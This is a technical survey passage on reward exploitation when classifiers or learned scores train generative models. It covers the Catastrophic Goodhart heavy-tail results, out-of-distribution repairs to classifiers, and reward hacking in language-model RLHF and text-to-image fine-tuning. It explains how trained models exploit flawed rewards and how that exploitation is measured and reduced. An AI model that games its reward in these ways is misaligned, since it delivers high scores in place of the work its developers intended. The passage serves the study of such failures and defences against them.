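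In its own tests on even and odd digits, *$f$-Trajectory Balance* (2026) finds that relative trajectory balance earns high rewards but produces too many 0s among the even digits, because 0s are easier to tell apart from odd digits. The paper also compares losses based on different measures of the distance between two distributions. Losses that tend to concentrate samples in a few high-probability regions produced too many 0s or 6s, and this happened less with losses that favour covering the whole target. Even with a correct target, samples can be unevenly spread if training stops before reaching it.

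### Steering a diffusion model with a classifier

Classifier guidance uses the classifier while the diffusion model generates an image, so the diffusion model needs no further training. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, derive the method by applying Bayes' rule to each denoising step. At each step, the diffusion model draws the next, slightly cleaner image $x_t$ from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. To produce images of class $c$, it should instead draw from that Gaussian multiplied by $p(c \mid x_t)$ and rescaled.

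If the steps are small, $\log p(c \mid x_t)$ is nearly a straight line in the region where $x_t$ is likely to fall, with gradient $g$ at $\mu$. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function moves its mean and leaves its shape unchanged. Each step therefore becomes

$$x_t \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu + s\,\Sigma g,\; \Sigma)$$

with $s = 1$ in the derivation. Raising $s$ strengthens the classifier's influence. It replaces $p(c \mid x_t)$ with $p(c \mid x_t)^s$, much as a penalty of $a = 1/s$ would with log-confidence as the reward.

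The classifier in this formula has to classify unfinished images. In the first steps an image is almost pure noise, so the correct probability is about 0.1 for each of the ten digits, with a gradient close to zero. A classifier trained only on clean digits may still be confident about such an image. Its gradient could then steer the sample towards features that have little to do with the requested digit, before the image has any recognisable shape.

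Dhariwal and Nichol therefore train the classifier on images with added noise and give it the noise level as a second input. Each noisy image keeps the label of the clean image it was made from. The intermediate images then resemble the classifier's training data, as long as guidance does not push them far from it. They report raising $s$ by an order of magnitude without obtaining adversarial examples, and they use $s$ to trade diversity for image quality.

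The drawback is that a ready-made classifier won't work, because the classifier must be trained on noised inputs. *Posterior Inference with Diffusion Models for High-dimensional Black-box Optimization* (Yun, Om and colleagues, 2025) points out that the data for this training are often unavailable, and that such a classifier is hard to train when inputs have many dimensions. DPS and LGD-MC instead apply an ordinary classifier to an estimate of the finished image, but that estimate is unreliable while the image is still mostly noise. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* reports that, on the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 tasks, guidance by gradients, as in DPS, can be unstable and produce unnatural images.

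Relative trajectory balance needs a score only for finished images, so it can use an ordinary classifier. Venkatraman and colleagues also describe an optional design in which each denoising step includes the classifier's gradient, multiplied by a number that a neural network computes from the current image and step. Training can then reduce the gradient's influence where it is misleading.

### Rewards with extreme errors

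The score-gap formula covers the case where a few images score somewhat too high. If the reward is unbounded, the gaps can become extreme. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can then fail completely. They study language models fine-tuned on a reward learned from human judgements, but the mathematics applies to any generator with a prior.

They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a sample and $X$ is the error. The distribution of a quantity $X$ is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential decay:

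$$\lim_{t \to \infty} e^{bt}\,P(X > t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } b > 0$$

The central theorem is that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the prior, then for any target $M$ and any positive limit $\varepsilon$, some distribution has an average reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the prior below $\varepsilon$. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, such a distribution can get its reward almost entirely from error, and its samples may be no better on average than the prior's.

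The proof constructs the distribution by moving a little probability onto extreme samples. Suppose that a fraction $t^{-3}$ of the prior's samples have a reward above $t$, for every $t$ above 1. One sample in a billion then scores above 1,000. Raising that share to 1% increases the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. The same increase requires less KL divergence when the samples are more extreme. For example, raising the share of samples that score above a million from $10^{-18}$ to 0.001% also increases the average reward by about 15, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003.

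If the fraction above $t$ is $e^{-t}$ instead, the distribution is light-tailed and the trick stops working. Raising the fraction of samples above 1,000 to 1% now requires a KL divergence of about 10, as does raising the fraction above a million to 0.001%. Kwa and colleagues prove that for light-tailed rewards, the average reward must approach the prior's as the KL divergence shrinks to zero.

The theorem proves that bad distributions exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect that training against an ordinary KL penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, and that the outcome would depend on the details of training. Heavy tails also cause trouble when a developer instead keeps only the samples whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value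 of those samples approaches the average for all samples as the threshold rises.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real rewards have heavy tails, using two open reward models for language, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts generated by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's rewards on random tokens and Starling's on the generated texts were approximately normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards on random tokens were heavy-tailed.

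Random samples give little information about the far tail, so a separate search looked directly for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best sequence was so improbable under Llama that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 while raising average reward by less than 0.03. These two models showed no sign of the catastrophic case, though the search did not cover all sequences and light-tailed rewards only suggest light-tailed errors.

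A classifier's confidence cannot exceed 1, so no distribution can reach an arbitrarily high average confidence. For any reward between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the rise in the average to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the generator's KL divergence from the prior. A generator with a divergence of 0.01 can therefore raise its average confidence by at most about 0.07. Log-confidence cannot exceed 0, so it also rules out extremely high scores. Logits on valid images are bounded too, but the bound may be far too high to help.

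The limit has to apply to each sample's score. Kwa and colleagues show that applying a bounded function to the average reward does not help, because a few extreme samples can still push the average as high as needed. They also warn that a bounded reward can be the wrong reward. For example, if a trading program's reward levels off beyond a certain profit or loss, the program gets little or no extra reward for making huge gains or avoiding huge losses. This is less of a risk for a digit generator, because an image that is plainly a 3 leaves little room for improvement.

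Confidence is still an unsafe reward even though the theorem doesn't apply to it, since the gain of $5 \times 10^8$ in the earlier example came from a bounded score. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit when the error is light-tailed, but their proof requires the true value to be unbounded and the error to be independent of it. A classifier's error depends on the true value, because the classifier can overrate only images that aren't good examples of the class. They also construct a case in which errors occur only on samples of middling value. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from these samples, even though the errors average zero at every level of true value.

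### Good samples that the prior blocks

The bound limits good but unusual images as strictly as it limits static. Suppose one in a million of the prior's samples is a 3 in a rare but legible style. With $Z = 0.1$ and plain confidence as $R$, that style can make up at most one in 100,000 of the final samples. The formula contains only the prior's probability and the classifier's score, so it gives the same result for that style as for static with the same two values.

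Training can restrict the generator more than the target does. Venkatraman and colleagues note that a generator trained on its own samples is unlikely to find high-reward regions that the prior makes improbable. To address this, they take good examples from elsewhere, add noise to them step by step, and train the generator on the resulting paths in reverse. This helps only if the developer already has such examples.

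Losing unusual samples matters little for digits, since a generated 3 doesn't need to differ from every 3 in the data, but it matters more in design problems, where the aim is to beat everything in the data. Yun and colleagues search for inputs that maximise an unknown function, such as the performance of a simulated robot with 102 adjustable parameters. They train a diffusion model on the inputs tried so far and several networks to predict the function's value. They then use relative trajectory balance to sample from the diffusion model's distribution, reweighted by a score based on those predictions.

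When Yun and colleagues made the tilt too weak, the search kept returning to regions already known to be good and often settled on a local optimum. When they made it too strong, samples strayed far from the data and depended too heavily on the predictions, which slowed the search. No fixed setting removes this trade-off, so they update the prior after each round. They measure the true function on the new samples, add the results to the data and retrain both the diffusion model and the predictors. As a result, inputs that were improbable under the prior can become typical a few rounds later.

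This resembles the repeated retraining that Ferbach and colleagues studied, in which a classifier chose the images for each round and the original prior's influence faded. But Yun and colleagues check each batch against the true function, so a sample that only the predictors score highly gets a low measured value before the next prior is trained on it. These checks took up to 2,000 evaluations on the robot task and up to 10,000 on artificial test functions. For an image generator, each evaluation would require a person to look at a picture.

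## Making the classifier harder to exploit

A prior limits which images the generator produces but doesn't correct the classifier's mistakes. Developers can instead fix the classifier so that it no longer gives high scores to images unlike its training data.

Most published evaluations of these repairs measure only detection, meaning whether the repaired classifier scores a fixed set of foreign images, such as photographs of house numbers, lower than real test images. Using the classifier as a reward is a harder test, because training pushes the generator toward any images that the classifier still scores too highly.

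### Training for low confidence off the data

The cross-entropy loss has no term for images off the data, so the simplest repair is to add one. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, call the result the confidence loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{foreign}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

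$U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the new term. The term is zero when the classifier returns exactly these probabilities for every foreign training image.

The result depends heavily on which foreign images are used. Lee and colleagues trained with one foreign dataset and tested on others. The table shows the share of foreign images that scored below a threshold set to keep 95% of the real images.

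| Classifier | Foreign images in the test | Ordinary training | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, trained with CIFAR-10 as foreign | CIFAR-10 | 47.4% | 99.9% |
| | Photographs of scenes | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| | Gaussian noise | 56.1% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with house numbers as foreign | House numbers | 13.7% | 99.8% |
| | Photographs of scenes | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| | Gaussian noise | 2.8% | 3.3% |

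The CIFAR-10 classifier learned to reject house numbers and hardly anything else. To exploit it, a generator would only have to avoid images that look like house numbers.

Lee and colleagues argue that the most useful foreign examples lie close to the real data. In a two-dimensional test with 100 foreign points scattered over a large square, the classifier was wrongly confident in some regions near the data. When the 100 points were scattered over a smaller square around the data, the classifier was confident only on the data.

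A generative adversarial network (GAN) produces such examples for images by training a generator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the generator's samples from real data. An extra term in the generator's objective favours samples that leave the classifier uncertain, so the generator should produce samples near the edge of the data. Training alternates between the classifier and the GAN. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, this raised the share of scenes detected from 14.0% to 39.1%, so most still went undetected.

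Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, reverse the extra term. Their generator searches for samples outside the data distribution that the classifier is confident about, and the classifier then learns to be uncertain about them. For handwritten characters, the generator produced clear fragments of characters. The method detected out-of-distribution photographs better than Lee and colleagues' method, improving AUROC by about 12% on average. This training resembles exploiting a reward, but the reported tests again measure only detection. None of them trains a new generator against the finished classifier.

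### Searching for confident noise during training

Hein and colleagues used noise as the foreign images and compared two ways of training on it. The first method lowers the classifier's confidence on the noise images themselves. The second, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), first searches around each noise image $z$ for the nearby image with the highest confidence, then lowers the confidence there. It replaces the foreign term in the loss with

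$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\max_{|u - z| \le 0.3}\; \max_k\, \log p(k \mid u)\Big]$$

where the limit of 0.3 applies to each pixel. The table shows the average confidence in the top class for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
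| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| CIFAR-10 altered to mislead the classifier | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

After training on plain noise, the classifier gave new noise the lowest possible confidence, so the training would have looked completely successful on a detection test. But a short search near the same noise still found images with an average confidence of 0.985.

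ACET resisted that search even when it ran for 200 steps, compared with 40 in training, and the error on ordinary test images fell slightly. But the search stayed within the same distance of the same kind of noise as in training. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's confidence was no better than chance at separating images altered to mislead it from unaltered ones.

Hein and colleagues also repeated their test with noise scaled up and capped at full brightness, which put it outside the neighbourhood of the training noise. Although the ACET classifier for house numbers had an average confidence of only 10.1% on noise altered by the search, it was more than 95% confident on 50.2% of the scaled-up images. That share was 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and zero for MNIST. A generator that can produce images outside the neighbourhood could exploit the remaining overconfidence.

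Even a perfect result, in which all static got a confidence of 0.1 in "3", would not suit every training target. A generator that maximised the reward would produce genuine 3s rather than static, but one that sampled images in proportion to their reward would still produce mostly static, because there are far more static images than images of 3s.

### A class for everything else

Lee and colleagues assume that a classifier with low confidence at the edge of the data will also have low confidence farther out. Vernekar and colleagues tested this with two clusters of points, 20 units apart, closely surrounded by out-of-distribution training points. The classifier trained with the confidence loss was highly confident about many points far from both clusters within a square 100 units wide.

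Vernekar and colleagues then put the same foreign points into a third, "reject" class, and the new classifier assigned the distant points to it. Their explanation is that the reject class's logit can grow fastest along a ray, but they could not prove that training always leads to this outcome. Both methods worked when the foreign training points covered the whole square, but no training set can cover the space of images in that way.

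Lee and colleagues had tried a reject class and found that it did worse. Vernekar and colleagues suspect that the generated samples caused this. In their own two-dimensional test, the GAN's samples covered only part of the edge of the data.

A reject class also removes the floor of 0.1. If its logit is 10 above the logit for "3", the confidence in "3" is below 0.00005. In principle, the reject class could take enough of the probability on static for reward-proportional sampling to work, but its logit would have to be hundreds above the logit for "3" on nearly every image.

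Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, supply the missing guarantee by changing how the network computes the reject logit:

$$z_{\text{reject}}(x) = \sum_j w_j\, g_j(x)^2 + b, \qquad w_j > 0$$

The $g_j(x)$ are the features in the network's last layer. The ordinary logits are linear in these features, so the squares in the reject logit must overtake them as the features grow. Suppose there is one feature $g$, the logit for "3" is $5g$, and the reject logit is $0.1g^2 - 10$. At $g = 10$ the logits are 50 and 0, so the classifier picks "3". At $g = 100$ they are 500 and 990, so it picks the reject class.

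Rashid and colleagues prove that the classifier's confidence in an ordinary class can no longer tend to 1 as an input grows without limit. They also prove that, for ReLU networks, the reject class eventually gets the highest probability along almost every ray.

Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not cover the images a generator can produce. The reject logit also depends only on the last-layer features, so it cannot distinguish a real 3 from an image of fragments that produces the same features. For foreign inputs closer to the data, Rashid and colleagues add a training set of foreign examples, so the problem of choosing those examples returns.

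### Reading a density from the logits

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, store the missing factor $p(x)$ in the overall level of the logits, which has no effect on confidence. They define

$$p(x, c) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{Z}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 over all images and classes. Dividing the first formula by the second gives the ordinary softmax. Now suppose that one image has a logit of 12 for "3" and 2 for every other digit, while another has logits of 2 and −8. Both get a confidence of 0.9996 in "3", but the second image is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less probable.

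For an ordinary classifier these densities mean little, because nothing in its training fixes the overall level of the logits. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore train a joint energy-based model, which fits both factors at once. The cross-entropy loss fits $p(c \mid x)$. To fit $p(x)$, each update raises $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$ on real images and lowers it on images sampled from the model with 20 steps of Langevin dynamics towards higher density. If static had a high density, the sampler would tend to find it and training would lower that density.

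In a perfectly trained joint model, the logit contains the prior, so sampling images in proportion to $e^{z_c(x)}$ would give exactly $p(x \mid c)$, the distribution of real images of the class. Maximising the logit would still be a mistake, because the most probable image may not look like a typical one.

Training such a model is difficult. Nobody can compute $Z$, so developers can't use the likelihood to check whether training is working and have to inspect samples instead. Training regularly diverged for Grathwohl and colleagues, who had to restart it with a lower learning rate or stronger regularisation. Each sampling step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training is far slower than for a classifier.

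The density they obtained was also imperfect. It ranked a CIFAR-10 image above an image of a house number in only 67% of pairs, compared with 93% for an ordinary classifier's confidence.

One of their experiments does involve a search, which started from noise and altered each image until the classifier was more than 90% confident that it showed a car. The images still looked like unstructured noise when the search used the ordinary classifier, but they developed visible features of cars when it used the joint model. This is better evidence than a detection score that the joint model would work as a reward, but the experiment covered only one class, searched separately for each image, and didn't train a generator.

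According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), some later methods train more stably and with less compute but keep the sampling loop, while others replace the loop with a trained generator. The paper also reports that almost all tests of these models have used images.

### Classifiers trained against small changes

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to give the right answer even after someone has altered the image to mislead it:

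$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $L_\theta$ is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier with weights $\theta$, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change $\delta$. A linear classifier shows why adversarial training affects the gradients. In the earlier example, small changes to all 784 pixels added up to 7.84 in the logit gap. If the classifier instead relies on 40 stroke pixels with weights of 0.5, changing each pixel by 0.1 moves the gap by at most 2. Adversarial training therefore favours strong, concentrated features over faint patterns spread across the image, so a generator that follows the gradient is more likely to draw something a person can see.

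In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used a robust classifier to generate recognisable photographs. They drew a blurry starting image from a Gaussian distribution fitted to real images of a class, then changed it to raise the classifier's score for that class, staying within a fixed distance of the starting image. Their ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate.

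Two standard measures gave conflicting results. On ImageNet, the Inception Score was 259, better than the 233 of BigGAN, a leading generator at the time, but the Fréchet inception distance was 36.0, far worse than BigGAN's 7.4. The Inception Score depends on another classifier's confidence in the images. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to mislead other classifiers too. The images may therefore have scored better by exploiting this second classifier.

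The starting image also matters because it contains the average colours of the class and the typical relations between pixels, which act as a rough prior. When Grathwohl and colleagues searched for cars starting from noise, an adversarially trained network gave high confidence to images that had some structure but still looked unrealistic. Adversarial training had covered only small changes to real photographs, so it did little to constrain the network's confidence on images far from all of them.

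Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, used a robust classifier to guide an ImageNet diffusion model, which supplied a learned prior over images. They trained the classifier on noisy images altered to mislead it. The Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) was 2.85, compared with 2.97 for an ordinary guiding classifier and 5.91 without guidance, though diversity fell slightly.

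People compared 200 pairs of images, where both images in a pair were generated with the same class and random seed. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the image made with the robust classifier and 32.4% the one made with the ordinary classifier. The gain is real but small, perhaps because the diffusion model already prevents the ordinary classifier's worst failures.

Robustness and density modelling do not automatically come together. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) reports that joint energy-based models are far less robust than adversarially trained classifiers, and proposes training for both properties. For rewards based on human preferences, *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) considers an equally robust model impractical because it would need a very expressive network and too much labelled data. It smooths the existing reward instead.

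### Several classifiers at once

If classifiers make different mistakes, an image that exploits one of them should score lower on the others. A developer can reward the average score of an ensemble, or subtract a penalty for disagreement:

$$r(x) = \text{mean}_i\, s_i(x) - \lambda\, \text{sd}_i\, s_i(x)$$

Here $s_i(x)$ is the confidence from classifier $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. Suppose five classifiers score a speckled image at 0.99, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is about 0.3 and the disagreement is large, so the reward is low. If all five score it at 0.99, the average is 0.99 and the penalty is zero.

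An ensemble doesn't correct errors that all its members share, however many members it has. Members trained on the same data are likely to share errors because they all lack examples of the same foreign images. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images that exploited such errors in three networks at once, and a generator trained on an ensemble's reward can find them too.

Results from language models are similar. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports that, in several earlier studies, ensembles slowed exploitation of the reward but did not prevent it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward where ensemble members disagree or human ratings vary, and reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of exploitation in simple grid worlds. Those agents did train against the repaired reward, but a grid world has far less room for undetected errors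 than the space of images.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use disagreement to decide which samples need a KL penalty. They train an image generator on one reward and compare it with two other reward models that training does not optimise. The uncertainty of an image is

$$U(x) = w(x) - \text{mean}_n\, w_n(x)$$

where $w(x)$ is the share of the other images in the batch that it beats on the training reward, and $w_n(x)$ is the same share for the $n$th comparison model. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward, but only 20% and 30% on the others, has an uncertainty of 0.70. He and colleagues report that penalising roughly the most uncertain 10% of images is enough to prevent exploitation.

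The method lets the generator move further from the prior where the models agree. But an artefact that all three overrate has an uncertainty near zero, so it may avoid the KL penalty that an ordinary method would apply. He and colleagues also replace the prior from time to time with a recent copy of the trained generator. An artefact that is already common then receives a smaller penalty, so preventing exploitation depends more on the comparison models.

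### Retraining on the generator's own samples

The remaining approach is to collect the images that exploit the classifier and train it on them. A GAN does this continuously. Its classifier, the discriminator $D$, returns the probability that an image is real, and training alternates between the two networks, as *Dual Discriminator Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) sets out:

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

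For a fixed generator, the best discriminator has a simple form. An image with probability $a$ in the data and $b$ under the generator contributes $a \log D + b \log(1 - D)$, which is largest at

$$D(x) = \frac{a}{a + b}$$

Static has $a$ close to zero, so once the generator produces it regularly, the best discriminator scores it near zero. A fixed classifier would keep scoring it 0.9999 however often the generator produced it. With a classifier that keeps training, a generator that uses an exploit often creates the training examples that remove it. If the generator matches the data exactly, $a = b$ everywhere and the best discriminator scores every image 0.5, so there is nothing left to exploit.

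This protection lasts only while both networks are training. A discriminator trained only on current samples gets no new examples of patterns the generator has abandoned, so those patterns may later score well again. Freezing the discriminator turns it back into a fixed classifier that a new generator could exploit. Keeping old examples is not enough by itself, since Nguyen and colleagues could still fool their digit classifier after repeatedly retraining it.

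Labelling images "real" or "generated" requires no human annotators, because the developer knows where each image came from, but these are the wrong labels for many purposes. A discriminator penalises good samples that are rare in the data, and a reject class filled automatically with generated images would eventually contain images that really are 3s. In such cases, the developer needs people to judge which samples are good.

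Labelling 10,000 digit images at two seconds each takes about 5.6 hours, and fifteen rounds take 83 hours. If each judgement requires three minutes of reading, a single round of the same size takes 500 hours. Labelling only the highest-scoring samples takes less time, but people still have to do some of the work that the classifier was supposed to replace.

The most direct recent tests of repaired rewards come from language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on people's judgements scores a language model's answers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* also trains the reward model on texts designed to mislead it, and reports that the repaired model is harder to exploit and that language models trained with it perform better.

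*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, against ordinary and adversarially trained reward models, using two strengths of KL penalty. With the adversarially trained reward models, the Llama models drifted less from their starting point, and a judge preferred their answers by a statistically significant margin. The judge was itself a language model, so it may share some errors with the reward models.

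Some papers on newer repairs still emphasize results on a fixed test set. *HARVE* (2026) edits the final layer of a reward model, without retraining, to remove its sensitivity to features associated with exploitation. Its benchmark contains 1,203 pairs of good and exploitative answers covering 13 known patterns. Better scores on those pairs cannot show whether a language model trained on the edited reward would find a new pattern to exploit.

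## Artefacts in image generators trained on learned rewards

Developers of text-to-image generators usually use a learned score as the reward, which estimates how much people would like an image or how well it matches the prompt. They rarely have a class confidence to use because these generators take a written prompt instead of one of ten classes. Training on learned scores produces garish colours, extra limbs and merged objects more often than static, probably because the training starts from a model that can already produce good pictures.

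### Scores for preference, aesthetics and text match

To build a preference score, researchers show people two images made for the same prompt and ask which is better. A network then learns a score $r$ that tends to be higher for the preferred image. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a common choice, the two scores give the probability that a person prefers image A to image B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

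If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that A is preferred is 0.88. The formula is a two-class softmax with $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ as logits, and the usual loss is again cross-entropy. As with a classifier, the loss does not constrain the scores of images unlike those in the training data.

A classifier's confidence in a class levels off near 1, but a preference score usually still differs between good images, so training can keep raising it by small amounts. The preference score also combines several qualities into one number. If raters tended to pick the more colourful image, the score can end up rewarding colour itself.

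Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, review the scores used as rewards. The Human Preference Score (HPS) and PickScore are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a pair of encoders that turn images and captions into comparable lists of numbers. ImageReward is built on BLIP, another model of images and text, and the LAION aesthetic score applies a small network to CLIP's features.

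Other scores measure how well an image matches its prompt. Grounding DINO, an object detector, checks whether the named objects are present. ORM, a fine-tuned vision-language model, scores the match by the probability it gives to a particular answer, so its score is the closest of these to class confidence.

### Policy gradient and backpropagation

Developers can train on these scores with policy gradient, the form of reinforcement learning that DDPO uses. This method needs only the value of the score. They can also backpropagate the score's gradient into the generator's weights. Backpropagating through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, so most methods use fewer steps. DRaFT often backpropagates through only the last step, while ReFL stops the denoising early, estimates the finished image in one step and scores the estimate.

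*ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) points out that backpropagation and policy gradients estimate the same gradient on average if the generator takes the same random steps. But backpropagation follows the score's exact gradient on every sample, including directions that raise the score without improving the picture. In a policy gradient, the randomness of the steps smooths out some of these directions, and clipping limits the size of each update. These effects should slow exploitation but don't prevent it.

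*ReDiF* compares the two methods for training a "student", a diffusion model that learns to produce in a few steps what its "teacher" produces in many. The reward is the similarity between the student's and the teacher's images, as measured by pretrained encoders. With the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 as teacher, the student started with a Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) of 31.45. Using a reward built on four encoders, policy gradient reduced this to 26.36 and backpropagation to 29.56. On small ImageNet pictures, policy gradient reached 18.60 and backpropagation 19.76, a gap smaller than the variation between policy gradient runs. The backpropagation runs also used a shortened path and no random steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gradient.

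Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the LAION aesthetic score and looked for semantic collapse, where images no longer show what the prompt asked for, and diversity collapse, where images become alike. DRaFT and ReFL reached high aesthetic scores, but prompt match and diversity fell sharply. DDPO, a policy gradient method, never reached a comparable score, and its diversity still collapsed quickly. Policy gradient methods may therefore look safer in some comparisons partly because they have raised the reward less.

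Backpropagation and reinforcement learning can produce similar visible defects. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* shows distorted lettering and malformed bodies after backpropagation, and Hong and colleagues found duplicated limbs and bent objects after reinforcement learning. The two studies used different generators and rewards, so these examples do not establish that either method causes artefacts that the other does not.

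Policy gradient can also use a reward that has no useful gradient, such as the size of a JPEG file. When Tighkhorshid and colleagues added a reward for small files, the pictures lost fine detail and moved towards large, dark, nearly uniform areas. A flat field of colour makes a very small file, so rewarding the intended effect also pushes the generator towards the degenerate one.

### Changes that an encoder does not register

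An encoder reduces an image to a much shorter list of numbers, and many different images share almost the same list. *ReDiF* turns this into a proposition about rewards. Let an image $I$ consist of $D$ numbers, and let the encoder $f$ return $d$ numbers, with $d$ smaller than $D$. The reward is

$$R(I) = S(z, f(I))$$

where $z$ is the encoding of the teacher's image and $S$ measures similarity. Both $f$ and $S$ must have continuous derivatives. Write $Df(I)$ for the table of derivatives that gives how fast each encoder output changes with each pixel value. The proposition states that for every direction $v$ with $Df(I)\,v = 0$,

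$$R(I + \epsilon v) = R(I) + o(\epsilon)$$

and that there are at least $D - d$ independent directions of this kind. The term $o(\epsilon)$ stands for a change that becomes negligible compared with the step $\epsilon$ as the step shrinks. The proof is the chain rule. The slope of the reward along $v$ is the slope of $S$ multiplied by $Df(I)\,v$, which is zero.

Suppose an encoder receives an image of two pixels with brightness $a$ and $b$, and returns only their product. At $a = b = 0.5$, the output is 0.25. Brightening both pixels by 0.01 raises the output to 0.2601, a change of about 0.01, while brightening one and darkening the other by 0.01 lowers it to 0.2499, a change of only 0.0001.

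Larger moves along the same straight line do change the reward, since the image $(1, 0)$ has a product of 0. But many small steps can follow a curve to the image $(1, 0.25)$, which has a product of 0.25. It therefore gets the same reward as $(0.5, 0.5)$, although one of its pixels is four times as bright as the other.

The encoder does not register the great majority of directions in which a real image can change. A 512 by 512 pixel colour image has 786,432 values. If the encoder returns 1,000 numbers, at least 785,432 independent directions leave the reward unchanged to first order. Combining four such encoders still leaves at least 782,432.

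These counts need caution, because any single differentiable score is flat in all but one direction at a given image. The encoder's blind directions are special because the score stays flat along them whatever the teacher's image is and however the developer measures similarity. The proposition also covers only the reward, and does not show that training moves the picture in those directions. Random updates and weights shared between images can cause such drift, which the reward does not correct, although a KL penalty may. The blind directions alone also cannot explain a reward that keeps rising, because only changes the encoder detects can raise it.

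Tighkhorshid and colleagues planned to train the Stable Diffusion student for 20 epochs. Late in that period, the reward stayed high or kept rising after the pictures had stopped improving. When they continued one run to 50 epochs, the example image stayed stable for a few epochs, but by epoch 35 it had structured artefacts that the reward did not penalise. They therefore used Fréchet inception distance on held-out prompts, instead of the reward, to choose the length of training.

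The four-encoder reward gave the best distance on both datasets, as one would expect if each encoder detects changes that the others miss. But on the ImageNet pictures, adding one particular encoder to CLIP worsened the distance from 18.84 to 23.21.

A reward that compares pixels directly has no encoder, so it has no blind directions of this kind. Tighkhorshid and colleagues report that generators take longer to over-optimise such rewards, but generators also learn slowly from them. On the Stable Diffusion task, the pixel reward's distance was 29.80, worse than that of every encoder-based reward.

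### Four rewards, one shared defect

Hong and colleagues compared rewards that developers use in practice. They used reinforcement learning to train four versions of Janus-Pro, a model that can both read and generate images, with a different reward for each: HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM, and HPS combined with Grounding DINO. Most runs lasted about 3,000 steps. Throughout training, they also tracked scores that were not part of the reward.

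When HPS was the reward, the pictures developed vivid backgrounds and unnaturally saturated colours. The aesthetic score rose with the reward, while scores for including the right objects and matching the text fell. Shortly after step 1,200, the HPS run's scores began to collapse.

Grounding DINO and ORM had nearly the opposite effect. They produced simple scenes with the named objects in the centre, which matched the prompts better but were less varied and less realistic. Preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores fell. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours remained oversaturated.

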